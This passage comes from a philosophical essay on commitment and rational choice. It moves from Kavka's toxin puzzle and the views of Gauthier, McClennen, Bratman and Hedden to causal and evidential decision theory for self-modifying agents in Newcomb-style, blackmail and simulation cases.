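| Removing the option | Puts her fortune in a trust she cannot draw on | She finds money elsewhere |

The ranking is rough, because a stubborn woman's resolution may outlast a small deposit. But resolving differs sharply from attaching a penalty. The deposit works like the Baron's with his notary. Paying would now cost her 101, so she has an ordinary reason to refuse, and she need not care that she made the deposit herself, or when. If she has only resolved to refuse, paying is still 90 units better, and the only consideration against it is her earlier decision.

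In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Chrisoula Andreou presents the resulting worry as a dilemma. A commitment to an option seems redundant if one prefers that option anyway, and irrational if one doesn't. Andreou thinks people sometimes need to commit to an option they don't prefer to get the benefits of cooperation or self-control. She also suggests that penalties and locked doors may be a needlessly roundabout way of getting those benefits, if a rational person can simply resolve to do something and then do it.

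### A million dollars for an intention

Testing whether a bare decision can give someone a reason requires a case without penalties, in which deciding brings all the benefit and acting brings none. Kavka (1983) invented one in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire shows someone, here called Clara, a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He offers her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money. A brain scanner that she has every reason to trust will determine whether she has the intention.

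| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| This evening | Clara signs the agreement |
| Midnight | The scanner checks whether she intends to drink |
| 10 a.m. | The million is in her account, or it is not |
| Afternoon | She drinks the toxin, or she does not |

Suppose she would give $5,000 to avoid a day's illness. Her gains are then as follows.

| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended to drink at midnight** | $995,000 | $1,000,000 |
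| **Did not intend to drink** | −$5,000 | $0 |

In each row, Clara does $5,000 better by not drinking. The table has the same structure as the one for Newcomb's problem. In Kavka's story, the recipient of the offer thinks of Newcomb's problem and looks for evidence that only drinkers get paid, but there is none because nobody has had the offer before. Newcomb's predictor forecasts an act, however, while the scanner only detects an intention. If Clara intends at midnight to drink and changes her mind at breakfast, the scanner's reading was still correct and she keeps the money.

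In the puzzle, the time of deciding and the time of acting don't serve the same purpose, as they usually do. When someone decides on Monday to see a dentist on Friday, the good comes on Friday, and the decision is useful because it gets her there. Clara's decision is useful only if she makes it before the scan, and all its benefits have arrived by mid-morning. She can decide at nine in the evening or at one minute to midnight, as long as she still intends to drink at the time of the scan, but a decision at one minute past midnight is worthless.

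### Whether Clara can form the intention

Clara's first thought is to intend to drink, collect the money and then change her mind. But a person who plans to change her mind doesn't intend to drink. Kavka remarks that, at most, she intends to intend it. Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests arranging that if she doesn't drink, she will lose all her assets to the political party she likes least, or be killed by a hitman. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. Muttering "I will drink that toxin" through gritted teeth does not seem to help either.

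Kavka concludes that Clara cannot form the intention to drink, or could do so only with extreme difficulty. He takes intentions to be dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. Clara has strong reason to *intend* to drink, but to form that intention she needs a reason to *drink*, and she has none. He thinks reasons for action constrain what people can intend, much as evidence constrains what they can believe.

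Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, doubts that the lack of a reason to drink the toxin is what stops her from intending to drink it. He invents Ted, whom an evil genius forces to drink any non-lethal toxin that comes near him, unless the genius knows that Ted will drink it on purpose. When the billionaire makes Ted the offer, Ted reasons that he will be ill whatever he does, so he may as well intend to drink and be paid for it. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, and he will have no reason to abandon this one, since dropping it would not spare him the illness. He decides to drink the toxin in a milkshake just after noon. He still has no reason to drink it, but he seems able to intend to.

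Unlike Clara, Ted is confident that he will drink. Mele mentions a modest proposal that nobody can intend to do something while believing that she won't, or probably won't, do it. Clara may be unable to intend to drink because she knows herself well enough to expect that she won't. But if Ted drinks intentionally, then either he has some reason to drink after all or people can act intentionally without a reason, which many philosophers have thought impossible.

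*Toxic intentions* reports three experiments on the ordinary concept of intention, which did not support the rule that one can't voluntarily intend what one has no reason to do. People treated intentions as just as voluntary as decisions. This counts against Kavka if he was describing what people mean by the word, though it leaves open whether anybody could form the intention the scanner is meant to detect. Philosophers who accept that there is some obstacle also disagree about what it is. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, says the hard part has been pinning down which constraints on intention the puzzle reveals.

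If Clara needs only confidence, she may be able to get it in a more ordinary way than Ted's. She could be the sort of person who carries out her plans, and know that she is. If she is rational, that would work only if carrying out this plan were rational.

### Gauthier's plans and Parfit's bomb

David Gauthier believes that it would be. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994), he begins from the aim that one's life should go as well as possible. He denies that someone with this aim should compare the effects of the acts open to her each time she acts, because people who deliberate that way can have worse lives than people who adopt good plans and stick to them. MacIntosh (2022) sets out two of Gauthier's principles. The first is that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that it will be rational to do it. The second is that it is never rational to act on an intention if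 one expects that this will leave one's life worse than if one had never had the intention.

Clara's plan to drink meets that second condition. If she intends to drink and does, she ends up with $995,000, whereas she would have had nothing if she had never intended to. Intending to drink and then abstaining would leave her with $1,000,000, but, as she found, nobody can adopt that as a plan. The best plan she can adopt in advance therefore includes drinking, and Gauthier thinks this makes it rational to drink.

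Critics call this *bootstrapping*, because merely intending an act seems to create a reason to do it. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, identifies the principle at work: if it is rational to intend an act in circumstances one foresees, and those circumstances arise, then it is rational to do the act, whatever one prefers by then. Usually the justification runs the other way, and an intention is rational because the act is. Clara's intention was rational because of the million, but drinking does nothing to bring her the money and only puts her in bed for a day.

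One could reply that Clara made a promise to herself by forming the intention. Levy answers that she made it purely for gain, so breaking it would wrong nobody, and that her earlier self already has what it wanted. At most she has a practical obligation, which comes from her overall self-interest, as does her reason for avoiding the illness. By the afternoon the only difference between drinking and not drinking is the pain, so her self-interest favors not drinking.

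Another reply is that intending to do something doesn't add a reason to do it. On this view, if Clara intends to drink the toxin and then doesn't, without having changed her mind, she is inconsistent, rather like someone with contradictory beliefs. This seems right, and it stops the bootstrapping, but it doesn't require her to drink, because she can also become consistent again by painlessly dropping the intention.

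Gauthier replies that his critics assess the act by itself, when they should assess the whole course of action it belongs to. Levy thinks this fails to rule out what he calls rational irrationality, where it could be rational for Clara to make herself intend an act that would be irrational to perform.

On Gauthier's principles, it is irrational for the Baron to carry out his threat, and so irrational for him to intend to. If he threatens the Countess, she refuses and he reveals the affair, he ends with −100, whereas he would have had 0 if he had never formed the intention to reveal it. This result may be welcome, but the same reasoning also works against the Countess. Suppose she resolved on Tuesday to refuse all blackmailers, and a Baron who didn't bother to find out has bound himself to his threat. Keeping her resolution would then leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so Gauthier's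 principles do not require her to keep it. But her resolution could deter other barons only if they believed she would keep it even when it had failed to deter.

Parfit (2001) raises a similar case. A man repeatedly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to enslave his neighbour. The neighbour can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats and letting this show, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the man threatens to blow them both up unless the neighbour gives him a coconut. Gauthier once held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one could reasonably expect that having it would be best. On that principle, the neighbour should ignore the threat and die rather than hand over the coconut. Gauthier later held instead that it is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that *in acquiring it* one made one's life go better. Faced with the bomb,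 the neighbour no longer has reason to believe this, so he may hand over the coconut.

Clara does have reason to believe it, since the money is in the bank, so on the revised principle she should drink. But the revision makes Gauthier's position harder to defend, because it allows that a disposition may have been worth acquiring and still not be worth acting on. Parfit thinks this is true in general. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he had described a robber who orders a householder to open a safe and threatens to shoot the householder's children if he refuses. The householder takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer move him. Taking the drug is rational, but the mad things he does under its influence are still irrational. If Clara could take a pill that made her intend to drink the toxin, Parfit could advise her to take it without thinking any better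 of drinking the toxin.

Gauthier can answer that this advice is useless to somebody who has no pill. If Clara agrees with Parfit, she expects to be rational in the afternoon and therefore not to drink, so she can't form the intention and gets nothing. Parfit's defenders can reply, as two-boxers do about Newcomb's problem, that the billionaire has chosen to reward irrationality. Kavka had seen that the agent would have to give up acting rationally, intending rationally, or some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she needn't drink to be paid. Gauthier keeps them all by changing what makes an act rational. This would be more persuasive if he could explain, without mentioning the million, what is good about drinking at three in the afternoon.

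### Sophisticated and resolute choosers

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends a position close to Gauthier's by comparing *sophisticated* and *resolute* choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer later and adopts only plans that she will then want to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best when judged from the start, and carries it out because she adopted it.

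The sophisticated Clara foresees that in the afternoon she will prefer not to drink. She concludes that she cannot plan to drink, and makes nothing. If the contract allowed it, she would gladly pay a lawyer, say, $50,000 to draw up a penalty clause, and would be left with $945,000 after her day of illness. The resolute Clara forms the intention, drinks, and has $995,000. She saves the lawyer's fee because she can rely on herself to drink.

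These sums make a good case for *being* resolute. It is less clear that they make a case for drinking, because the resolute Clara could have a further $5,000 worth of comfort by leaving the vial alone. McClennen sees the problem as coordination between a person's earlier and later selves, but the later Clara already has what the earlier one could give her, so she gains nothing by coordinating. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) also object that resolute choice seems to leave the agent too little to do when the time comes. If her ranking at the time of the resolution settles everything, she resembles a machine locked into its plan. The same notes criticize sophistication for leaving people to give in to temptation. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) is largely a critique of Gauthier and McClennen.

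Bratman looks for a middle position, on which some old decisions bind and others don't. He discusses the toxin alongside ordinary temptation in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009). The course notes give his *no-regret condition* in two parts. At the end of the plan, you would be glad if you had stuck with your resolution and would regret it if you hadn't. A man who has resolved to have only two drinks at a party may want a third. Tomorrow he will be glad if he refused it and sorry if he didn't, so he should stand by his resolution, even though he would rather drink now. But if Clara drinks the toxin, tomorrow evening she will be ill, with a million dollars that she would have had anyway. If she doesn't drink it, she will have nothing to regret, so her intention doesn't support drinking it.

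Bratman's test sorts the two cases as most people would. But regret depends on what a person cares about. Kavka mentions in passing those strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person *would* regret leaving the vial alone, so she passes the test, and she might well win the million. She differs from Clara in her pride, and both of them could have made the same decision at the same minute. We therefore learn more from the test about which desires to act on, the passing or the lasting ones, than about whether the decision itself has any authority.

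Edward Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, also offers a counterexample to the condition, and argues that commitment depends on a complex kind of self-trust. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, describes the underlying problem. Forming an intention is supposed to make it rational for a person to follow through, even if she would abandon the intention if she deliberated again. But surely what is rational for her when she acts depends on how things look to her then. He thinks that people who commit themselves expect the story they are in to carry them along. This is a believable account of how many resolutions survive, but it helps less with Clara's case, because she has a free afternoon to think about the vial.

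### If only the present counts

Brian Hedden rejects the idea that a past decision could bind anyone. In his 2015 book *Reasons without Persons* he defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what is rational for a person at a time depends only on her mental state at that time. Her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes should affect her just as her beliefs about other people's attitudes do. Yesterday's decision may be good evidence if she was calm and well informed when she made it, but so may a decision that a sensible friend made on her behalf.

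Part of the case for this comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine copies Clara overnight and destroys the original, leaving two women who both remember deciding to drink. If old decisions bind the people who made them, we have to work out which of the two, if either, is Clara before we can say what it is rational for them to do. Hedden thinks we should be able to answer questions about rationality without settling that first.

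A simpler pair of women makes a sharper test. Clara decided last night to drink. Dora received the same offer and decided nothing, but the scanner malfunctioned and credited her with the intention, and she woke with a false memory of having formed it. Each now has a million dollars, dislikes being ill and believes that she decided to drink. (If Dora remembered correctly, the two would differ in their beliefs, and the test would no longer isolate the decision.)

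| Answer | Clara, who decided | Dora, who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Kavka | No reason to drink, and deciding to was barely possible | No reason to drink |
| Gauthier | Should drink, as part of a plan that made her life better | Has no such plan to carry out |
| McClennen | Should drink, because she adopted the plan | Has adopted no plan |
| Bratman | Need not drink, since she would not regret abstaining | Need not drink, for the same reason |
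| Parfit | Irrational to drink, however useful the intention was | Irrational to drink |
| Hedden | Whatever is rational for Dora | Whatever is rational for Clara |

Only Gauthier and McClennen distinguish between the women, and Gauthier's later principle makes it doubtful that he does. The principle depends on what one has *reason to believe* about acquiring a disposition, and Dora has as much reason as Clara to believe that she acquired one and benefited from it. If her false memory has also given her the disposition, the principle seems to imply that she should drink too.

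Time-slice rationality has its own problem, which is that a series of reasonable choices can add up to a bad result. Suppose someone has to choose between training as a lawyer and training as a doctor, and neither is better for her. She decides on law, switches to medicine the next morning, and keeps switching every morning after that. Each choice is as reasonable as the alternative, but after ten years she is neither a lawyer nor a doctor. Hedden compares such failures to those of groups whose members each act rationally but together do badly. Andreou describes saving for retirement in a similar way: each of a person's successive selves would like the others to do the saving, but all of them would rather everyone saved than nobody did. The comparison explains how the loss comes about, but many people will feel that a person is more responsible for such a loss than a group is.

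In practice, the student's first decision has lasting effects. She has bought textbooks, told her parents and, most importantly, still *intends* to study law. That intention is part of her present state, so it can matter today on Hedden's view. A classmate with the same beliefs and desires who never decided has no such intention, and the two may reasonably act differently today. Hedden denies only that the past decision matters apart from its present effects.

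If Clara's intention and Dora's false memory have left them in the same state of mind, they now differ only in their pasts. It is hard to believe that one should make herself ill and the other need not, when neither could find out by reflection which one she is. A defender of resolute choice can say that Dora would drink too, and that her mistake would be about her past, not about what is rational. That position is consistent, but it gives weight to a decision even though nobody present can detect whether it was made. Someone who thinks Dora should drink for the same reason as Clara has to find that reason in something other than an actual decision, perhaps in what it would have been best to decide.

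## When a late commitment is worth less: causal and evidential decision theory

Clara could not win her million because her evening decision would not make her drink in the afternoon. A computer program that can rewrite its own code does not have this problem, because it will do whatever the new code specifies. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) differ on what such a commitment is worth and whether its worth depends on when the program makes it.

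### Binding oneself at seven o'clock

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article from an online encyclopedia, describes an agent that follows CDT and, at 7:00 in the morning, gains the ability to rewrite itself. Later that day it will face Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who forecasts its choice from a scan of its code. Suppose he is right 99 per cent of the time and scans the code at either 8:00 or 6:00.

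If the scan is at 8:00, he will read the new code. Binding itself to take one box is then worth $990,000 to the agent, while leaving its code alone and taking both is worth $11,000. EDT gives the two choices these values, and here CDT does too, because rewriting the code affects the forecast.

If the predictor scanned the agent at 6:00, nothing the agent does at 7:00 can affect the result. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full.

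| At 7:00 the agent | Scan at 8:00 | Scan at 6:00 |
|---|---|---|
| binds itself to take one box | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| leaves its code alone | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Under CDT, binding at 7:00 gains $979,000 if the scan is at 8:00 and forgoes $1,000 if the scan is at 6:00. The commitment and the predictor's skill are the same in both cases, since he can foresee the rewrite from the 6:00 scan as well as he can read the new code at 8:00. But CDT counts only what an act causes, and rewriting the code at 7:00 cannot affect a scan made at 6:00.

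An agent that reasons like this will also change its mind about commitments it has already made. In an example from Arbital, before the predictor arrives, the agent pays $100 to have an assistant stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. After the predictor has gone, the agent unexpectedly gets the chance to pay another $100 to send the assistant away. It pays, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. The agent wants money throughout, but at 7:00 it would pay up to $979,000 to control what it does later, and after the scan it would pay up to $1,000 to escape that control.

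Causal decision theorists need not see this as a fault. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends the theory against a harder example from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, while betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

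| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the agent could settle both choices at once, it would not bet that the predictor was right, because each plan with that bet does worse in both columns than some plan with the other bet. But by the time it bets, it has already chosen its boxes and is nearly certain that the predictor foresaw the choice, so it bets that he was right, even though it has learned nothing relevant in between. On the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, the agent takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and expects $125, although it knows that taking both boxes and betting the other way would bring $175.

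Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts like someone else's. Two players who would both be better off if they cooperated are not irrational for failing to, since neither can choose for both. Judging the agent by the best overall plan wrongly assumes that it now controls its later acts.

This answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well. If the agent at 7:00 and the agent after the scan are like two people, it is no surprise that one pays for a restraint and the other pays to remove it. The reply also shows why the power to rewrite one's code matters so much to a causal decision theorist. An agent with that power controls its later acts and can therefore choose among whole plans, though it still has to decide which plan to install.

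### The successor that CDT would build

A plan that always takes one box gives up $1,000 whenever the predictor scanned before 7:00. Under CDT, the agent does better by writing code that takes both boxes in that case and one box if the predictor scanned after 7:00. Decision theorists call this program *Son-of-CDT*.

The same division appears when the other party is a copy of the agent. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a CDT agent with this timetable.

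| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can rewrite itself |
| 2 | Somebody copies it |
| 3 | Each of the two agents can rewrite itself |
| 4 | They play the prisoner's dilemma against each other |

At time 1 the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate with its copy. The copy will inherit the new code, so the agent will receive 2 instead of 1. Suppose it misses that chance. At time 3 each agent regards the other's choice as beyond its influence, leaves its own code alone and defects, and each receives 1. Yet whatever reasoning leads one of them to rewrite itself must lead the other to do the same, since they are identical. (A programmer who altered just one of the two at time 3 would be in a different position. Making that one defect really would be profitable, as Soares and Fallenstein agree, because the other would stay as it was.)

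The agent has the same preferences at time 1 and time 3. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that telling an agent to maximise expected utility does not fully specify what it should do. It also needs a rule for working out what would happen if it acted differently, and the results of CDT's rule depend on when the agent applies it. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at some time t will try to prevent later changes by permanently adopting the standard it has at t. It will then do well in every problem of this kind that begins after t and badly in those that began earlier.

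The cutoff time stays fixed even if the program later builds successors. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, they all inherit the moment at which the original CDT agent first wrote code. Suppose Son-of-CDT, created at 7:00, designs a new program at noon. Son-of-CDT already takes one box when the predictor scanned at 9:00 and has no reason to change that, so its design will keep 7:00 as the cutoff. A CDT agent that could not rewrite itself until noon would set the cutoff at noon, and its successors would take both boxes after a 9:00 scan. The two lines of successors could differ in this way permanently, even if their abilities and goals were identical.

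Son-of-CDT's choice depends on whether the rewriting causally affects the forecast, so 7:00 is only a convenient approximation of the dividing line. Suppose somebody saves a snapshot of the agent's code at 6:59 and gives it to the predictor, who studies it at noon and works out everything the agent will do, including the rewriting. He makes his forecast five hours after the rewriting, but he would have made the same forecast if the rewriting had accidentally failed. Son-of-CDT therefore takes both boxes. It would take one box if he had reached the same forecast by watching the new program at work.

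Distance can have the same effect as an old snapshot. No signal travels faster than light, so a predictor four light years away who makes his forecast an hour after the rewriting cannot have received news of it. He might still know enough about agents of this type to forecast correctly, but Son-of-CDT ignores his forecast when it chooses, even though the forecast came later by the clock.

By the same test, if a predictor based its prediction on a person's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist would consider any commitment that person made too late to help.

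### Whether the exception is worth writing

Some people who have discussed Son-of-CDT online doubt that a CDT agent would write the exception for early scans. They argue that at 7:00 the agent is choosing between programs, not boxes, and that a program that always takes one box would collect more money, because even a predictor who scanned at 6:00 would have foreseen that choice. They see no reason for an agent that wants money to write a clause that will cost it the million.

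The usual answer is that the agent deciding on the clause expects to profit from it. If the scan is at 8:00, a program with the clause and a program without it do equally well. If the scan was at 6:00, the program with the clause brings $1,000 more, whatever the box contains. The doubters rely on a correlation between the earlier forecast and the new program, but CDT ignores correlations that the act doesn't cause. An agent that took this correlation into account at 7:00 would also do so when it faced the boxes, and would take one box without rewriting anything.

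One skeptic imagined a CDT agent choosing a successor to run its affairs, but later acknowledged assuming that the predictor would make a new prediction when a new successor appeared. On that assumption, the prediction does depend on the rewriting, so there was no early scan to make an exception for.

Another suggested that the disagreement comes from adding self-modification to a theory that wasn't designed for it. If the original agent chooses its successor's general method but not its individual decisions, it might not write exceptions. This is partly right. If the agent can install only a program that always takes one box or a program that always takes both, it calculates that taking one box gains $979,000 for every late scan and loses $1,000 for every early one. It would therefore install the one-boxing program if it expected more than about one predictor in 980 to scan late. It would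 also omit an exception that cost more to write than it could bring in. But these are reasons of economy, and they disappear when exceptions are cheap to write and the amounts at stake in early predictions are large.

The standard description of Son-of-CDT also assumes that other parties respond to what the agent does, not to how it decides. Arbital imagines a being who fills the box only for agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A CDT agent that expected to meet many such beings would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically. The successor it builds depends on what it expects to encounter, and Arbital offers the rule about 7:00 only as a general description of that successor.

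Arbital's larger complaint is that the exception is unprincipled. If someone recommended weighing evidence carefully on every subject, except that one should believe anything Fred from accounting says, we would suspect that something had gone wrong with the recommendation. The comparison is not quite fair, because a causal decision theorist can explain that 7:00 is special because the agent's choice of code starts to have effects then. But this explanation will satisfy only those who already think that a rational agent should consider only the effects of a choice.

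### Blackmail from an old copy

In Newcomb's problem, the exception is worth $1,000 to the CDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein, who want a theory that could guide very capable artificial systems, describe a case where much more depends on it. A wealthy program trades on the stock market. A researcher with a copy of its code has written a computer virus that would cost both of them $150 million. Once he releases the virus, the program can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He can predict the program perfectly from its code and, because he dislikes risk, will release the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay.

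If he does release the virus, CDT recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But a CDT program that anticipated the danger would bind itself to refuse before he copied its code. He would then read the new code, expect a refusal and not release the virus.

In what Soares and Fallenstein call the *Retro Blackmail* problem, the researcher has the program's original code, and the program knows this. Before he decides whether to release the virus, the program gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse blackmail. His decision will take into account whether the program would install the patch, which he works out from the original code. The program can reason about the version he studies as follows.

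| | The version he studies would install the patch | The version he studies would decline it |
|---|---|---|
| **Installs the patch** | no virus, loses nothing | virus, refuses, loses $150 million |
| **Declines the patch** | no virus, loses nothing | virus, pays, loses $100 million |

A CDT program treats the column as already settled. Declining is never worse and sometimes $50 million better, so the program declines. The researcher works this out from the original code and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that a program certain that the other version would decline might pay up to $49 million to avoid receiving the patch. A less certain program would pay correspondingly less.

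Even if the researcher has not yet obtained the code when the patch becomes available, the case is still like the snapshot from 6:59 for a CDT program, because he will obtain an old version. Building a successor first doesn't help either, because Son-of-CDT makes an exception for threats based on the original code and gives in to them too.

Schwarz's reply about control doesn't cover this case, because the program can use the patch to control its later conduct and chooses not to. Causal decision theorists have an older reply that does. James Joyce, in a passage from *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* that Arbital quotes, imagines Rachel, who takes the $1,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem, and Irene, who leaves it and is rich. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the type of person who leaves the money. But she is wishing for the options Irene had, and she doesn't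 think Irene chose well. The trading program might similarly wish it had started with different code, which installing a patch today can't change.

The reply is consistent, but it is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem. The prediction about Rachel was finished before she chose, whereas the researcher has not yet acted when the program declines the patch. He is asking only whether the original code leads to declining, and the program answers that question when it declines. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory on which the program would reason that the version he studies will reach the same conclusion it does, and would therefore install the patch. Someone who prefers CDT must hold that the program is right to reject this reasoning and has merely been unlucky in what the researcher knows.

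### Evidential decision theory and the date of learning

An EDT agent would not need to bind itself at 7:00, because it takes one box anyway. Its choice also doesn't depend on whether the scan was at 6:00 or will be at 8:00, since either way taking one box is excellent evidence that the money is there.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) calculate this difference in dollars. Before the prediction, their agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Signing makes the predictor expect the agent to take one box, and the agent will do so because the fine is larger than the $1,000 in the transparent box. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, they obtain these values.

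| Plan | Value according to EDT | Value according to CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both boxes | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Do not sign, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Do not sign, take both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The EDT agent refuses to sign and expects $990,000. The CDT agent signs, because $700,000 is more than the $501,000 it expects from its best alternative. Everitt and colleagues note that it signs only if it can do so before the prediction. Signing afterwards would cost it $300,000 and gain it nothing.

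The CDT figures for not signing assume an even chance that the opaque box is full. But an agent that knows it will take both boxes and trusts the predictor should expect only about $11,000 without the contract. The assumption therefore understates what an early commitment is worth to a CDT agent, though it doesn't change which plan the agent prefers.

EDT has its own deadline, which is when the agent learns the prediction. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once it has looked, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so an EDT agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, whatever it saw. Foreseeing this, it prefers not to look, which seems odd when the information is free. A CDT agent is indifferent to looking because it takes both boxes whatever it knows.

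How much the EDT agent loses by looking depends on how one extends the theory to a series of choices. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the first, the agent treats only its next action as evidence. Looking is no evidence about the contents of the box, so the agent considers the box equally likely to be full or empty and expects $501,000 from looking and then taking both boxes. In the second, the agent treats its whole future policy as evidence. A policy of taking both boxes is evidence that the predictor left the box empty, so the agent expects only $11,000 from looking. In both versions, the agent expects $990,000 if it does not look.

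Suppose that somebody will open the opaque box in front of the agent at noon, and that the predictor, years ago, took into account whether the agent would bind itself. At 11:00 an EDT agent has good reason to bind itself to take one box whatever it sees. Binding is evidence that the box is full, so the agent expects $990,000 if it binds itself and $11,000 if it doesn't. At 12:01, binding would only cost it $1,000. These figures match those for the CDT agent at 7:00, but they don't depend on the date of the scan. The EDT agent has to bind itself before it learns what is in the box.

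An EDT agent can also want to bind itself against an act that would be good news. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading program that assigns a 0.4 per cent chance to a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He then writes to ask for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and he expects the program to pay, or there is a scandal and he expects it to refuse. His letter explains all this.

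Once the letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying, because a program that pays has no scandal and loses $100 million, while one that refuses has a scandal and loses $150 million. Before the letter arrives, EDT favors a policy of refusing. A program disposed to pay gets a letter whenever there is no scandal and loses about $100.2 million on average, counting the rare scandals. The average loss is only about $0.6 million for a program disposed to refuse, which gets a letter only when there is a scandal. An EDT program should therefore bind itself to refuse if it can do so before the letter arrives, though it will prefer not to be bound once it opens the letter. A CDT program doesn't need the commitment, because it would refuse anyway on the grounds that paying cannot prevent a scandal.

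### An agent that may be the prediction

These results all assume that the agent knows whether the prediction has already been made. Several writers have questioned this assumption, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006. A very accurate predictor might make his prediction by simulating the agent. The simulated agent would see two boxes and have the same memories as the real one. An agent facing the boxes therefore can't tell whether it is the real agent, choosing after the prediction, or the simulation, whose choice the predictor is about to use.

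Cooper and colleagues work out what CDT then recommends. Suppose that the agent gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A CDT agent that accepts this takes one box without ever having bound itself. By the same formula, it would do so even if it thought the probability that it is the simulation was just over one in a thousand.

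The argument also applies to the program that declined the patch. If it might be the version the researcher is studying, installing the patch could stop him from releasing the virus. Suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of being that version, and expects the other version to decline. Installing the patch then saves $100 million if it is the version he is studying and costs $50 million if it is the real program, for an average gain of $25 million. This gives a simulated program a reason to install the patch only if it cares about the real program's money, and not just its own brief existence.

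With a less reliable predictor, it is harder to say what the agent should believe. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time as flipping a coin. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates the agent and follows its choice. The agent must then divide its belief between a world in which it chooses once and a world in which it chooses twice. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle has the same structure: experimenters wake a woman once or twice, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. Some philosophers think the agent should still give heads and tails equal probability, which makes the probability that it is the simulation one quarter. Others would weight each world by its expected number of choosers, which makes it one third. CDT favours one box on either figure, but the calculation now depends on a disputed question about probability.

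The predictor may also not run anything like a simulation. He might rely on questionnaires, or on a rule that happens to work. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even then the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction, because in their view what matters is whether something behaves exactly as the agent does. This is a much stronger claim than the original one, since it is much harder to imagine wondering whether one is a written prediction than whether one is a detailed simulation.

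Cooper and colleagues describe each predictor or imitator by a function that gives its behaviour for every probability with which the agent might choose each act. All their methods require this function to be continuous, and some also require it to be differentiable, so that it has a well-defined slope everywhere. Continuity rules out a predictor who fills the box only for agents *certain* to take one box and leaves it empty for an agent with the slightest chance of taking both. They show that in some discontinuous cases no reasonable way of assigning such beliefs will always make CDT agree with the policy that was best from the earlier standpoint. They also assume that, once the policies are fixed, the parties' actions at different times are independent random draws, and find that they cannot drop this assumption.

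Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee is only that CDT permits the policy that was best beforehand. CDT may permit other policies too. The agent also can affect either the prediction or its own real act, but never both at once, and it does not know which one it is affecting.

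## Acting as one would have committed to act

A causal decision theorist who wonders whether she is the prediction will arrive at the best earlier policy only under special conditions. Some decision theorists arrive at it directly by adopting a different rule for choosing, which is to do now whatever it would have been best to have committed to doing, whether or not one ever made the commitment. An agent who follows this rule needs no contract, patch or vow, so she need not have made one by any particular date.

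To apply the rule, she compares policies instead of acts. Let s run over all the ways things might have turned out, and let P(s) be the probability of each before she observed anything. The value of a policy π is

W(π) = Σ P(s) × u(π, s),

where u(π, s) is what she gets in s if π is her policy, including anything she gets because somebody foresaw that policy. She finds the policy with the highest W and does what it prescribes for the situation she is in. The usual method is to take account of her observation o first, and then to value each act a that is open to her:

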